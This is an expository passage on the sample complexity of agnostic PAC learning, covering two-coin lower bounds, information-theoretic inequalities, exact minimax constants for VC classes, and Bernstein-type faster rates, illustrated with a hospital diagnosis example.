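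Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran introduced partial concept classes in 2021 and showed that ERM can fail on them. They gave another learner, but its sample size had an extra factor of ln²(d/ε) multiplying d. Zou removed this factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (November 2026). The optimal sample size is therefore of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², as for ordinary predictors, although the largest gap need not tend to zero.

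Zou generalises the Rademacher complexity by counting an undefined answer as a failure to match the random sign, whichever sign it is. Chaining then bounds this complexity by a constant times √(d/n). In the example above, the complexity is zero because no predictor can match a negative sign. But this complexity no longer bounds the largest gap. The proof for ordinary predictors used the fact that multiplying a random sign by the diagnosis leaves a random sign. This step fails for an undefined answer, which is wrong for both diagnoses, so its loss does not depend on the diagnosis. In the example, the losses on n sick patients can form any pattern of zeros and ones, so the Rademacher complexity of the losses is 1/2.

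The learner therefore has to use the generalised complexity differently. To predict a held-out patient's diagnosis, it draws a probability β at random between 0 and 1/2 and flips each of the other diagnoses with that probability. It then finds the smallest number of errors that any predictor in the class makes on all n patients, once with "yes" as the held-out diagnosis and once with "no". The diagnosis that allows fewer errors is the better guess, and the learner averages these guesses over the random flips to get a score between −1 and 1.

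Zou proves that the average loss of these scores, when each patient is held out in turn, equals the smallest empirical risk in the class plus half of the generalised complexity. The proof tracks how the smallest number of errors changes as β rises from 0 to 1/2. At β = 0 the diagnoses are the real ones, so the smallest number of errors divided by n is the smallest empirical risk. At β = 1/2 the diagnoses are coin flips, and the smallest number of errors depends only on the generalised complexity. The scores measure the rate of change in between, so adding them up gives the total change. To get a single predictor, Zou averages the scores from samples of increasing size and uses fresh records to choose a cut-off.

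The result concerns the number of records, not the amount of computation. For each prediction, the algorithm as written goes through all 2^(n−1) ways of flipping the other diagnoses, and must find the smallest number of errors twice for each way.

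## A lower bound from two biased coins

Up to logarithmic factors, the upper bounds for single predictors, finite classes and classes of finite VC dimension all shrink like 1/√n. Examples with coin flips show that no proof can give a faster rate for all distributions, either for the generalisation gap of a fixed predictor or for the excess risk of a learner.

### The gap of one predictor

Suppose that the textbook threshold is wrong for exactly half of all patients. Its errors on n records then behave like the heads in n flips of a fair coin. By the central limit theorem, the empirical risk is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). The mean absolute value of a centred normal variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 times its standard deviation, so

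> E|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≈ 0.399/√n.

For 10,000 records this is 0.0040. On average, the number of errors misses 5,000 by about 40.

The approximation is already good for small samples. Abraham de Moivre showed that, for an even number n of flips, the expected distance between the number of heads and n/2 is exactly n/2 times the probability of getting n/2 heads. With ten records this is 5 × 252/1,024 = 1.23 errors, or a mean gap of 0.123, while the approximation gives 0.126. *Small Width, Low Distortions* (2015) proves that the relative error of the approximation shrinks no faster than 1/n, which matches a known upper bound.

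If the threshold errs with probability p, the leading term of the mean gap is √(2p(1−p)/(πn)). *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation* (2026) confirms this and gives a full series of corrections. For p = 0.08 and 10,000 records, the mean gap is 0.0022. The constant is smaller than for a fair coin, but the gap still shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

With a fair coin and a large sample, the absolute gap exceeds 0.98/√n about 5% of the time. For a fixed predictor, a margin that holds with probability 95% for every distribution therefore cannot be smaller than about 0.98/√n. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.36/√n, so a better proof could reduce the margin by at most 28%, however many records there are.

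However, if diagnoses are fair coin flips, a learner does no worse than the best predictor, because all predictors are equally bad. A case is hard for learners only if the choice of predictor affects the error and the records contain too little information to make that choice reliably.

### Two coins

*Agnostic Learning* (Kanade, 2017) describes a simple case of this kind. The class contains only two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1", where 1 means the patient has the disease. The diagnoses are independent flips of one coin, which lands on 1 with probability either 1/2 + γ (the plus coin) or 1/2 − γ (the minus coin). The learner sees n flips but does not know which coin produced them.

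With the plus coin, "always 1" has risk 1/2 − γ and "always 0" has risk 1/2 + γ. With the minus coin, the risks are the other way round. The wrong choice therefore costs an excess risk of 2γ and the right one costs nothing, so

> expected excess risk = 2γ × P(wrong choice).

Learning in this problem is the same as telling the two coins apart.

The number of 1s in n flips has mean n/2 + nγ or n/2 − nγ, and its standard deviation is about √n/2. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.05, the means are 5,500 and 4,500 and the standard deviation is 50, so a learner will practically never confuse the coins. With γ = 0.0001, the means are 5,001 and 4,999. The learner can do little better than guess, but a wrong guess raises the expected loss by only 0.0002. The hardest coins lie in between. With γ = 0.004, the means are 5,040 and 4,960, so the wrong coin often looks more plausible, and a mistake raises the expected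 loss by 0.008. In general, the coins are hardest when the distance between the means, 2nγ, is comparable to √n. Then γ and the increase in expected loss from a mistake are both of order 1/√n.

Kanade contrasts this with realisable learning, where the corresponding task is to distinguish a coin that never lands on 1 from a coin that lands on 1 with probability at least ε. A single 1 identifies the second coin, and about 1/ε flips are enough to expect one. For ε = 0.02, 149 flips are enough to tell the coins apart with probability 95%. The two coins near 1/2 require thousands of flips for the same reliability, because either coin can produce any sequence.

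The construction also works for the hospital's thresholds. Suppose all patients have the same marker level. A threshold below that level gives "yes" for everyone and a threshold above it gives "no", so the hospital again has only two options. The same argument works for any class with two different predictors, since we can place all the data at an input where their predictions differ.

### How often every learner must choose wrongly

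Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of the n diagnoses under the plus coin and the minus coin. For a given learner, let A be the set of samples on which it chooses "always 0". The learner errs with probability P₊(A) under the plus coin and P₋(not A) under the minus coin. An inequality that Bretagnolle and Huber published in 1978 bounds the sum of these probabilities from below:

> P₊(A) + P₋(not A) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P₊‖P₋)).

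If the KL divergence is small, no learner can have a low error probability under both coins.

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof based on Alexandre Tsybakov's textbook. Each possible sample contributes either its P₊-probability or its P₋-probability to the left side, depending on the learner's choice. The left side is therefore at least s, the sum over all samples of the smaller of the two probabilities. The larger ones add up to 2 − s. For each sample, the smaller probability times the larger one is P₊P₋, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

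> (Σ √(P₊P₋))² ≤ s(2 − s) ≤ 2s.

The sum on the left is the average of √(P₋/P₊) under P₊. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so this sum is at least exp(−KL(P₊‖P₋)/2). Squaring this bound gives 2s ≥ exp(−KL(P₊‖P₋)), which proves the inequality.

The divergence is easy to compute because it adds up over independent flips. For one flip, it is

> 2γ ln((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) ≈ 8γ²

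for small γ, so for n flips it is about 8nγ². The larger of the two error probabilities is at least half their sum, and hence at least exp(−8nγ²)/4. Multiplying by the cost of a mistake shows that for one of the two coins

> expected excess risk ≥ (γ/2) exp(−8nγ²).

If γ = 1/√(8n), the exponent is −1 and the right side is about 0.065/√n. For 10,000 records, every learner therefore has an expected excess risk of at least 0.00065 on a coin with γ = 0.0035. Setting γ = 1/(4√n) gives a slightly stronger bound of about 0.076/√n.

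The constant depends on the inequality used. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) replaces the factor ½ with exp(−1/e) ≈ 0.69, which raises the bound to 0.105/√n. An older inequality by Mark Pinsker gives a still larger bound. It implies that the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − √(KL(P₊‖P₋)/2), which is about 1 − 2γ√n here, or 1/2 when γ = 1/(4√n). One of the error probabilities is then at least 1/4, so the expected excess risk is at least 0.125/√n.

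### The exact constant

For this class, we can also find the best learner and calculate its excess risk directly. If a sample contains k ones, its probability under the plus coin divided by its probability under the minus coin is

> ((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ))^(2k−n).

This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when more than half of the diagnoses are 1. A learner that follows the majority therefore picks the coin that makes the sample more likely, so the sum of its error probabilities equals s, the smallest possible value. When n is odd, its two error probabilities are equal by symmetry, so no other learner has a lower worst-case error probability over the two coins. In this class, majority vote is also ERM, since the predictor that agrees with more of the records has the smaller empirical risk.

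With the plus coin, majority vote fails if the number of 1s falls below n/2, which is nγ below its mean. In units of the standard deviation √n/2, this distance is z = 2γ√n. Writing Φ for the distribution function of a standard normal variable, the normal approximation gives an error probability of Φ(−z), and so

> expected excess risk ≈ 2γ Φ(−z) = zΦ(−z)/√n.

The product zΦ(−z) is largest at z ≈ 0.752, where it equals 0.170. For 10,000 records, the hardest coin has γ = 0.0038. Majority vote then picks the wrong predictor 22.6% of the time, and the wrong predictor has an excess risk of 0.0075, so the expected excess risk is 0.0017.

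*Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2018) proves that the minimax excess risk in this problem approaches 0.16997…/√n as n grows. Its explicit lower bounds show that the constant is already at least 0.155 for five records and 0.1685 for fifty. With a single record, the constant is exactly 0.125. The hardest coins then land on 1 with probability 3/4 or 1/4, so following the one available diagnosis is the wrong choice a quarter of the time, and the excess risk is 1/2 when it is wrong. The paper also treats richer classes, where the VC dimension enters the formula.

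The table compares the bounds on the worst expected excess risk of the best learner for this class. Both upper bounds apply to majority vote. The Hoeffding bound comes from maximising 2γ exp(−2nγ²) over γ, and the mutual-information bound is the earlier √(ln M/(2n)) with M = 2.

| Method | Constant in front of 1/√n |
|---|---|
| Bretagnolle–Huber with factor 0.5 | at least 0.076 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber with factor 0.69 | at least 0.105 |
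| Pinsker's inequality | at least 0.125 |
| Exact limit | 0.170 |
| Mutual information | at most 0.589 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | at most 0.607 |

The upper bounds have the right power of n but are about three and a half times too large. A hospital that used one to choose its sample size would collect about twelve times as many records as it needs for a given expected excess risk.

### How many examples a guarantee needs

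A hospital may want the excess risk to be below ε with probability at least 1−δ. We can set γ = ε/2, so that the wrong predictor has an excess risk of exactly ε. The learner must then choose correctly with probability at least 1−δ for either coin. Its two error probabilities add up to at most 2δ, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives 2δ ≥ exp(−8nγ²)/2. Solving for n shows that the hospital needs at least about

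> n ≥ ln(1/(4δ))/(8γ²) = ln(1/(4δ))/(2ε²)

records. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,000.

Conversely, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error probability of majority vote by exp(−2nγ²), so ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² records are sufficient, or about 15,000 in the example. This holds for every distribution of diagnoses, not only the two coins. If the coin is closer to fair, a wrong choice adds less than 0.02 to the expected loss, and if it is more biased, the majority is wrong less often. The general formula for finite classes gives 21,900 records because it allows for four ways in which a gap could be too large, although only one of them can make the vote wrong.

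Both sample sizes grow like 1/ε² and like ln(1/δ), so neither factor is an artefact of the upper bound. They differ by a factor of about seven, and the number of records actually required lies between them. By the normal approximation, a majority vote needs about 6,800 records to bring its error probability down to 5%. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use Slud's 1977 inequality to give a lower bound on the error of a majority vote that holds at every sample size. This bound raises the necessary number of records from 2,000 to about 4,150.

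The next table shows how the requirements for ε = 0.02 change with the allowed failure probability.

| δ | Necessary, Pinsker | Necessary, Bretagnolle–Huber | Needed by majority vote | Sufficient, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,800 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 6,900 | 23,900 | 34,500 |
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 15,500 | 56,500 | 69,100 |

Pinsker's inequality gave the better constant for the expected excess risk, but it fails for small δ. Canonne explains that its bound becomes vacuous once the divergence exceeds 2, so it is equally uninformative for moderately large and enormous divergences. However small δ is, Pinsker's inequality cannot be used to prove that more than 1/(4γ²) records are necessary, which is 2,500 here. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays informative for any finite divergence, so it can be used to prove that the factor ln(1/δ) is necessary.

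As δ shrinks, the number of flips that majority vote needs approaches Hoeffding's number instead of the lower bound. *Information tools for analyzing tests* (Garivier, 2023) proves that Hoeffding's constant is essentially the right one in this limit. The Bretagnolle–Huber argument compares the two biased coins with each other, but the samples that lead to errors look as if they came from a fair coin. The divergence of a fair coin from either biased coin is only about 2γ² per flip, a quarter of 8γ². Both biased coins therefore produce fair-looking samples with probability roughly exp(−2nγ²), and any choice the learner makes on such a sample is wrong for one of the coins.

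The smaller number is correct if the hospital doesn't have to fix the sample size in advance. Garivier describes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear. As δ tends to zero, the test needs about ln(1/δ)/(8γ²) flips on average, a quarter of Hoeffding's number. Most samples clearly favour the correct coin well before the end, and only the rare samples that look fair require the full length.

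*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same inequality to evaluations in which people choose between two options. Each judgment is a coin flip, and the task is to decide whether the coin is fair. If 52% of people prefer one option, each judgment contributes a divergence of about 0.0008. An evaluation therefore needs at least 2,000 judgments to keep the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed preference at 5% each.

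In the two-coin problem L* is close to 1/2, so even the best predictor is nearly useless. But a problem can be hard without being almost pure noise. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, mix uncertain patients with others whose diagnosis is always 0, which lets them set L* to any level below 1/4. For every class of VC dimension greater than 2 and every ε up to L*, they prove that a learner needs at least L* ln(1/(4δ))/(4ε²) examples on some distribution with that best-in-class risk. With L* = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bound is only about 100 examples, but it grows like ln(1/δ)/ε² as ε and δ shrink.

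### A coin that changes with the sample size

The hardest coin has γ = 0.0038 for 10,000 records and γ = 0.00038 for a million. One may object that collecting more records does not change the hospital's patients, so we learn little about any real population from a sequence of ever fairer coins.

An upper bound for all distributions has to hold for every coin at every sample size. Suppose someone claims that a learner's expected excess risk is at most 5/n on every distribution. With 10,000 records, that limit is 0.0005 for every coin. But at that sample size every learner has an expected excess risk of about 0.0017 on one of the coins with γ = 0.0038, so the claim is false, even though refuting it for a million records would require a different coin.

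If we fix the target excess risk instead of the sample size, the coins also no longer depend on n. A hospital that wants an excess risk below 0.02 has to be able to distinguish the two coins with γ = 0.01, and it cannot do so with 95% reliability from fewer than 2,000 records. For a fixed coin, though, the excess risk falls much faster than 1/√n as n grows.

### Cleverer and randomised learners

The lower bound holds for any learner, regardless of its computing time or how it uses the sample. It holds even if the learner knows γ and only has to identify which of the two coins it faces. Neither the marker levels nor the order of the diagnoses helps identify the coin. Only the number of 1s matters, and majority vote already makes the best use of it.

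A learner might instead return a rule outside the class, which answers 1 for some patients and 0 for others. If it answers 1 for a share q of patients, its excess risk is 2γ(1−q) with the plus coin and 2γq with the minus coin. These are the expected excess risks of a learner that picks "always 1" with probability q, so allowing such rules does not improve on randomisation. An even split, for instance, has excess risk γ with either coin. At the hardest γ this is 0.376/√n, more than twice the 0.170/√n of majority vote.

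Randomisation does not help either. A randomised learner is equivalent to a deterministic learner drawn at random before seeing the sample. The sum of its two error probabilities is therefore an average of such sums for deterministic learners, none of which is below s. Kontorovich and Pinelis show that the learner need not even break ties at random. If the vote is tied, the learner can adopt the first diagnosis in the sample, and this rule is minimax among all learners, randomised or not. Two records are therefore no better than one, because the rule follows the first record whether or not the second agrees with it.

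A learner can do better only if it has information from outside the sample. If the hospital already knew that fewer than half of its patients have the disease, it could choose "always 0" without looking at any records, but its guarantee would no longer cover the plus coin.

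## Lower bounds that grow with the class, and their exact constant

The two-coin problem shows that the excess risk can be as large as 0.170/√n, but this lower bound is the same for every class with at least two predictors. The upper bounds grow with the class, like √(ln M) for M predictors and √d for VC dimension d. To find out whether that growth is also unavoidable, we need a problem that gets harder as M or d increases.

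### A coin for every shattered point

The hospital that compares a weighted sum of nine blood markers with a cut-off uses a class with d = 10. Suppose it sees only ten types of patient: those with no raised marker and, for each marker, those with only that marker raised. Patients with no raised marker get "no" if the cut-off is 1 and "yes" if it is −1. With either cut-off, patients with one raised marker get "yes" if its weight is 2 and "no" if its weight is −2. The class can therefore give the ten types any combination of answers, which means that it shatters them.

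Let the ten types be equally common, and let each have its own coin for the diagnoses. The coin lands on "yes" with probability 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, and the hospital does not know which. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of directions, and for each of them some predictor in the class gives the more likely answer for every type. A wrong answer for one type costs 2γ on a tenth of all patients, so

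> L(ĥ) − L* = (2γ/d) × (number of types with the wrong answer).

The hospital's 10,000 records include only about 1,000 patients of each type, and records of one type give no information about another type's coin. The hospital therefore has ten separate two-coin problems, each with n/d records. The hardest coins for n records had γ of order 1/√n, so the hardest coins for n/d records have γ of order √(d/n). With such coins, every learner gets a constant fraction of the types wrong on average, so its excess risk is also of order √(d/n).

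The same construction works for every class of VC dimension d, since all the data can lie on a set of d points that the class shatters. A learner gains nothing by returning a rule from outside the class, because the class already contains every labelling of these points.

### Averaging over the directions

A learner may do well on some of the 1,024 distributions by luck, for instance by answering "yes" for everyone when most coins favour "yes". We therefore average its expected excess risk over all the distributions. The largest value is at least the average, so a lower bound on the average that holds for every learner is enough.

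The average splits into one term for each type. Consider a type with k records, and pair up the distributions that differ only in the direction of this type's coin. The records of the other types look the same under both members of a pair, so the learner has to tell two coins apart from k flips. Majority vote does this best. Writing b for 2γ, its error probability, averaged over the two directions, is at least (1 − b√k)/2. The number k varies by chance around n/d, and since the square root is concave, the mean of √k is at most √(n/d). Hence

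> average expected excess risk ≥ (b/2)(1 − b√(n/d)).

The right side is largest at b = √(d/n)/2, where it equals 0.125√(d/n). For d = 10 and 10,000 records, this is 0.0040. The bound holds whenever n is at least d/4, because b is then at most 1.

This way of averaging over independent directions is called Assouad's method, after Patrice Assouad. Audibert (2009), in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*, gives a general version for other losses and for coins whose bias varies within a type. This version leads to the same 0.125.

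The construction also applies when d is much larger than n. Let each coin always land on the same side, so that L* = 0. As with the student ID numbers, a learner mislabels on average half of the types missing from its records. At least d − n types are missing, so the expected excess risk is at least (1 − n/d)/2, which is 0.495 for 10,000 records and a million shattered points. For fixed n, this bound approaches 1/2 as d grows. Devroye and Lugosi conclude that when d is infinite, no nontrivial guarantee holds for all distributions.

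### The exact minimax excess risk on d points

The constant 0.125 is too small because (1 − b√k)/2 is only a lower bound on the error probability of majority vote. Kontorovich and Pinelis work with the exact probability. The two-coin calculation, with n/d in place of n, then gives an expected excess risk of about

> 0.16997√(d/n)

when n/d is large. For d = 10 and 10,000 records, this is 0.0054. The hardest coins have γ = 0.0119, so they land on "yes" 51.2% or 48.8% of the time. Majority vote gets each type wrong with probability 22.6%, or 2.3 of the ten types on average, and each wrong type adds 0.0024 to the expected loss.

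The number of records per type is random, so the proof must also show that uneven counts cannot help the learner. Kontorovich and Pinelis prove that the error probability is a convex function of the number of records when interpolated between its values at 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on. Even numbers need separate treatment because adding a second record to the first does not reduce the error probability. By convexity, types with few records add more errors than types with many remove.

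The best learner on these points is a voting rule. For each type, it returns the majority diagnosis in the records. If the vote is tied, it returns the first diagnosis recorded for that type, and if the type has no records, it picks either diagnosis with equal probability. Reversing a coin's direction does not change the rule's expected excess risk, so that risk is the same on all 1,024 distributions. The rule is therefore minimax, because its worst case over the directions equals its average and no other learner has a smaller average.

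No other distribution on the same ten types is much worse for the voting rule. If type j has probability p_j, it has about np_j records and contributes at most about 0.170 × p_j/√(np_j) = 0.170√(p_j/n) to the expected excess risk. The sum of the √p_j is largest, at √d, when all types are equally common. So the total is never much more than 0.170√(d/n), and the upper and lower bounds agree in the limit.

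ERM is also a voting rule on these points, since the predictor with the fewest errors predicts the majority answer for each type. It differs from the minimax rule only when a vote is tied or a type has no records, because ERM may then choose either answer. The resulting difference in worst-case expected excess risk is at most of order d/n. In the example, it is about 0.0001, so every version of ERM has a worst-case expected excess risk of at most about 0.0055 on ten types of patient.

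Kontorovich and Pinelis compute a lower bound of 0.168√(d/n) for 5 records on 2 points and 0.175√(d/n) for 50 records on 20 points. Both constants are within 3% of the limit, even with only two and a half records per point.

All these hard cases have L* close to 1/2. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) shows that ERM is no longer optimal when L* is treated as a parameter alongside d and n.

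### Older constants and a corrected textbook

Lower bounds of order √(d/n) were known long before the exact constant. Devroye and Lugosi credit these bounds to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and a 1993 paper by Hans Simon. Their own 1995 proof uses Assouad's method with a cruder inequality for each point. The table gives the constants for the expected excess risk.

| Lower bound | Constant in front of √(d/n) |
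|---|---|
| Devroye and Lugosi, for L* near 1/2 and with d − 1 in place of d | 0.0046 |
| Theorem in a 1999 textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett | 0.00087 |
| Audibert | 0.125 |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis, in the limit | 0.170 |

The 1999 theorem has such a small constant because it concerns probabilities, and the table lists only what it implies for the expectation. It states that if n/d is at least 12.8, then for every learner there is a distribution on which the excess risk exceeds √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64. For the hospital, √(d/(320n)) is 0.0018. Kontorovich and Pinelis raise the probability from 1/64 (1.6%) to 23.8%, or keep it at 1/64 and replace 320 by 41.3, which raises the hospital's lower bound from 0.0018 to 0.0049. If n/d is only known to be at least 3, the 23.8% becomes 22.7% and the 41.3 becomes 49.6.

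To get from expectations to probabilities, they use the fact that the excess risk can't exceed 2γ on these distributions, since at worst the learner gets every type wrong. If the expected excess risk is E, then for every ε below 2γ

> P(excess risk > ε) ≥ (E − ε)/(2γ − ε).

This inequality is pessimistic because it allows for a learner that gets either every type wrong or almost none. With the hardest coins and ten types, a single wrong type raises the risk by 0.0024, which is more than 0.0018. Majority vote gets at least one of the ten types wrong with probability 1 − 0.774^10, or 92%, and no learner has a lower probability on average over the directions.

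Kontorovich and Pinelis also correct the 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which has 1/8 in place of 320. The smaller constant would be a stronger result, but it comes from a mistake in the calculation, and the textbook's proof actually gives 512. For large d, the bound with 1/8 is false. On d points, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most about 0.170√(d/n), and the excess risk varies around its mean only by an amount of order 1/√n, because errors on many points average out. It therefore almost never reaches the textbook's √(8d/n) ≈ 2.83√(d/n).

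These probability bounds supply part of a theorem, which Kanade states without a full proof, that agnostic learning with accuracy ε and failure probability δ requires a number of examples of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The sum is at most twice its larger term, so it is enough to prove a bound for each term separately, using shattered points for d/ε² and the two coins for ln(1/δ)/ε². With d = 10, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the shattered-point bound, with its constant of 41.3, gives a minimum of 605 records, while the two-coin bound gives about 4,000. With these constants, the VC dimension d determines the minimum only when it exceeds about 66.

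### The factor ln M for finite classes

The 2^d labellings of d points are also a finite class, with M = 2^d and d = log₂ M. Substituting this into 0.170√(d/n) gives

> 0.204√(ln M / n).

No proof can therefore remove the factor ln M from a bound that holds for every set of M predictors. With 10,000 records, the lower bound is 0.0054 for M = 1,024 and 0.0076 for M = 2^20 (about a million). The mutual-information bound √(ln M/(2n)) on the expected excess risk of ERM gives 0.0186 and 0.0263 for the same two classes. These values are about 3.5 times the lower bounds, the same ratio as for two coins.

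Lecué (2007) shows in *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption* that, for the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the 0-1 loss, the optimal rate without an assumption about the noise is √(ln M/n), even for learners that return weighted averages of the M predictors instead of choosing one. ERM attains this rate, and so does a learner whose weights fall exponentially with the number of errors. For losses with more curvature, the optimal rate can be (ln M)/n, as Lecué shows in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*.

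Some sets of 1,024 predictors are harder to learn from than the labellings of ten points. Suppose that the answers of M predictors for each patient are independent coin tosses, and that the diagnosis agrees with one of them, the good predictor, with probability 1/2 + γ. All the others have a risk of 1/2, so choosing one of them gives an excess risk of γ. When M is large, the lowest empirical risk among these others on n records is about √(ln M/(2n)) below 1/2. The good predictor stands out only if γ is larger than that. If γ is slightly smaller, too many predictors fit the records about equally well, and no learner can find the good one. The worst-case excess risk therefore approaches √(ln M/(2n)) as M grows, provided that n is much larger than ln M. This equals the mutual-information bound, so that bound has the right constant for the hardest large classes. The convergence is still incomplete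 for M = 1,024 and n = 10,000, where a learner that must return one of the predictors has an expected excess risk of about 0.0095 at the hardest γ, roughly half the upper bound of 0.0186.

Some sets of M predictors have bounds that do not grow with ln M. For thresholds, the Rademacher complexity of 0.016 bounds the expected excess risk of ERM on 10,000 records, however many thresholds the class contains. The formula with ln M already gives 0.0263 for a million thresholds.

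### A lower bound on the largest gap

A bound that covers every predictor in the class must be at least as large as the largest gap. For this quantity, fair coins are enough. Let the diagnoses of all ten types be fair coin flips, so that every predictor has a risk of 1/2 and no learner has any excess risk. ERM still follows the majority for each type, so its errors fall below one half of the records by the amount by which each majority exceeds a tie. For m flips of a fair coin, this amount is 0.399√m on average. With d types and n/d records each, the expected gap of ERM is

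> (1/n) × d × 0.399√(n/d) = 0.399√(d/n).

For the hospital, this is 0.0126. ERM has an empirical risk of about 48.7% when its true risk is 50%. The gap varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.003, and it exceeds 0.0176 about 5% of the time. Any margin that holds for the whole class and every distribution with probability 95% must therefore be at least about 0.0176. The margin from Sauer's lemma was 0.138.

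This lower bound applies to every class of VC dimension 10, since each shatters some set of ten points. It is more than twice the lower bound on the excess risk, so a proof that bounds the excess risk of ERM by the largest gap in the class cannot reach the exact constant, even if it bounds the gap tightly.

### From 0.0054 to 0.126

The next table compares the bounds on the expected excess risk for d = 10 and 10,000 records.

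| Bound | Applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lower bound | every learner and every class with d = 10, on some distribution | 0.0054 |
| Mutual information | ERM on the 1,024 labellings of ten points | 0.0186 |
| Sauer's and Massart's lemmas | ERM on every class with d = 10 | 0.126 |
| Chaining with the constant 60 | ERM on every class with d = 10 | 1.90 |

The lower bound and the best general upper bound differ by a factor of 23. The difference in the number of records is much larger, because the bounds shrink with the square root of that number. Bringing the expected excess risk below 0.02 on every distribution takes at least 722 records, while the bound from the two lemmas requires about 600,000.

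Following the upper-bound proof on the ten types shows where the factor of 23 comes from. Replacing the excess risk by the largest gap raises 0.0054 to 0.0126. Symmetrisation doubles this to a Rademacher complexity of 0.0252. Massart's lemma, applied to the 1,024 possible patterns of answers, gives a bound of 0.0372. Together, these three steps lose a factor of about seven. All of that loss comes from the proof, because ERM's true worst case on ten types is close to 0.0054.

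The last step, from 0.0372 to 0.126, is different because Sauer's lemma allows for 10,000 patients with different marker levels. On those patients, a class with d = 10 may produce far more than 1,024 patterns, and some such classes may be harder to learn than the labellings of ten points. It is not known how much of this factor of 3.4 comes from harder classes and how much from slack in the proof.

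### The best constant over all classes

The constant 0.170 is the smallest that any class of VC dimension d can have when n/d is large, because every such class contains the hard case on d points, and the class of all labellings of d points contains nothing harder. The largest possible constant is unknown. Theorem 4.9 of Anthony and Bartlett's book implies that it is finite, but Kontorovich and Pinelis write that calculating it exactly seems to be "beyond the reach of current methods".

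The coin-tossing predictors show that the largest constant is well above 0.170. A set of 2^d predictors can shatter at most d points, and this one shatters d points if every combination of answers occurs among the patients. Its VC dimension is then d, and its worst-case excess risk approaches √(d ln 2/(2n)) = 0.589√(d/n) as d grows. Chaining gives an explicit upper bound of 60 on the constant for every class. For large d, the largest constant is therefore between 0.589 and 60, a range that corresponds to a factor of about 10,000 in the number of records needed.

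Recent work has focused more on the form of the bound than on its constants. In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues determined how the optimal excess risk depends on d, n, δ and L*, but only up to constants, and the constant in their upper bound is 200 million. *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026) improves a bound on gaps measured relative to the square root of the risk. The new bound's failure probability contains the number of patterns on 2n points multiplied by 3/2, where a 1993 result had 4. Whether 3/2 is optimal remains open. This factor matters little in practice because it enters the margin through a logarithm. For d = 10 and 10,000 records, replacing 4 with 3/2 subtracts about 1 from a term that Sauer's lemma bounds by 86.

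Even for thresholds on a single marker, where d = 1, the upper and lower bounds on the worst-case expected excess risk differ by a factor of about nine. The two-coin problem gives a lower bound of 0.170/√n, and the random-walk calculation of the Rademacher complexity gives an upper bound of 1.6/√n.

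## Faster rates when error or variance is small

In the hard cases that make the square-root rate tight, the diagnoses are nearly fair coin flips, so few hospitals would want to use even the best predictor. In *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, Massart and Nédélec (2006) call the worst-case view "over-pessimistic" because the rate improves from √(d/n) to d/n when the labels contain no noise. They also note that the known lower bounds for smaller values of L* still rely on labels arbitrarily close to fair coin flips.

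Noise affects the rate through v, the variance of a single loss. Hoeffding's lemma replaces v with its largest possible value, 1/4. Keeping v in the bound improves only the constant if v is a fixed small number, but it also improves the power of n if v shrinks together with the risk or excess risk.

### One predictor

Let Y be the loss of a fixed predictor h on one record, minus its mean. Then E(Y) = 0, E(Y²) = v, and since |Y| ≤ 1, no higher moment exceeds v in absolute value. Expanding the exponential and using k! ≥ 2·3^(k−2) gives, for 0 < λ < 3,

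> E exp(λY) ≤ 1 + (vλ²/2)(1 + λ/3 + (λ/3)² + …) ≤ exp(vλ²/(2(1 − λ/3))).

The same bound holds for −Y. Chernoff's technique then yields *Bernstein's inequality*: with probability at least 1−δ,

> L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The first term is Hoeffding's margin with v in place of 1/4. The second comes from the restriction on λ and shrinks like 1/n. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin for a threshold that errs on 1% of patients is 0.0025, compared with 0.0122 from Hoeffding's bound.

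The hospital does not know v, but for the 0-1 loss v is at most L(h). Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, use the inequality in this form:

> L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2L(h) ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The unknown risk L(h) appears on both sides of the inequality, so we solve a quadratic in √L(h). If h makes no errors on the records, the resulting bound on L(h) is about 2.6 ln(1/δ)/n, which shrinks at rate 1/n instead of 1/√n.

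Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains a sharper bound, from which the familiar square-root form follows. Minimising over λ with a coin's exact exponential moment, 1 − p + p exp(λ), instead of the lemma's quadratic bound, gives for a predictor of risk p and any q ≤ p

> P(L̂(h) ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n kl(q‖p)),

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) is the KL divergence between coins with error probabilities q and p. This is the *relative-entropy bound*. Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p−q)² by Pinsker's inequality, it is never worse than the square-root form.

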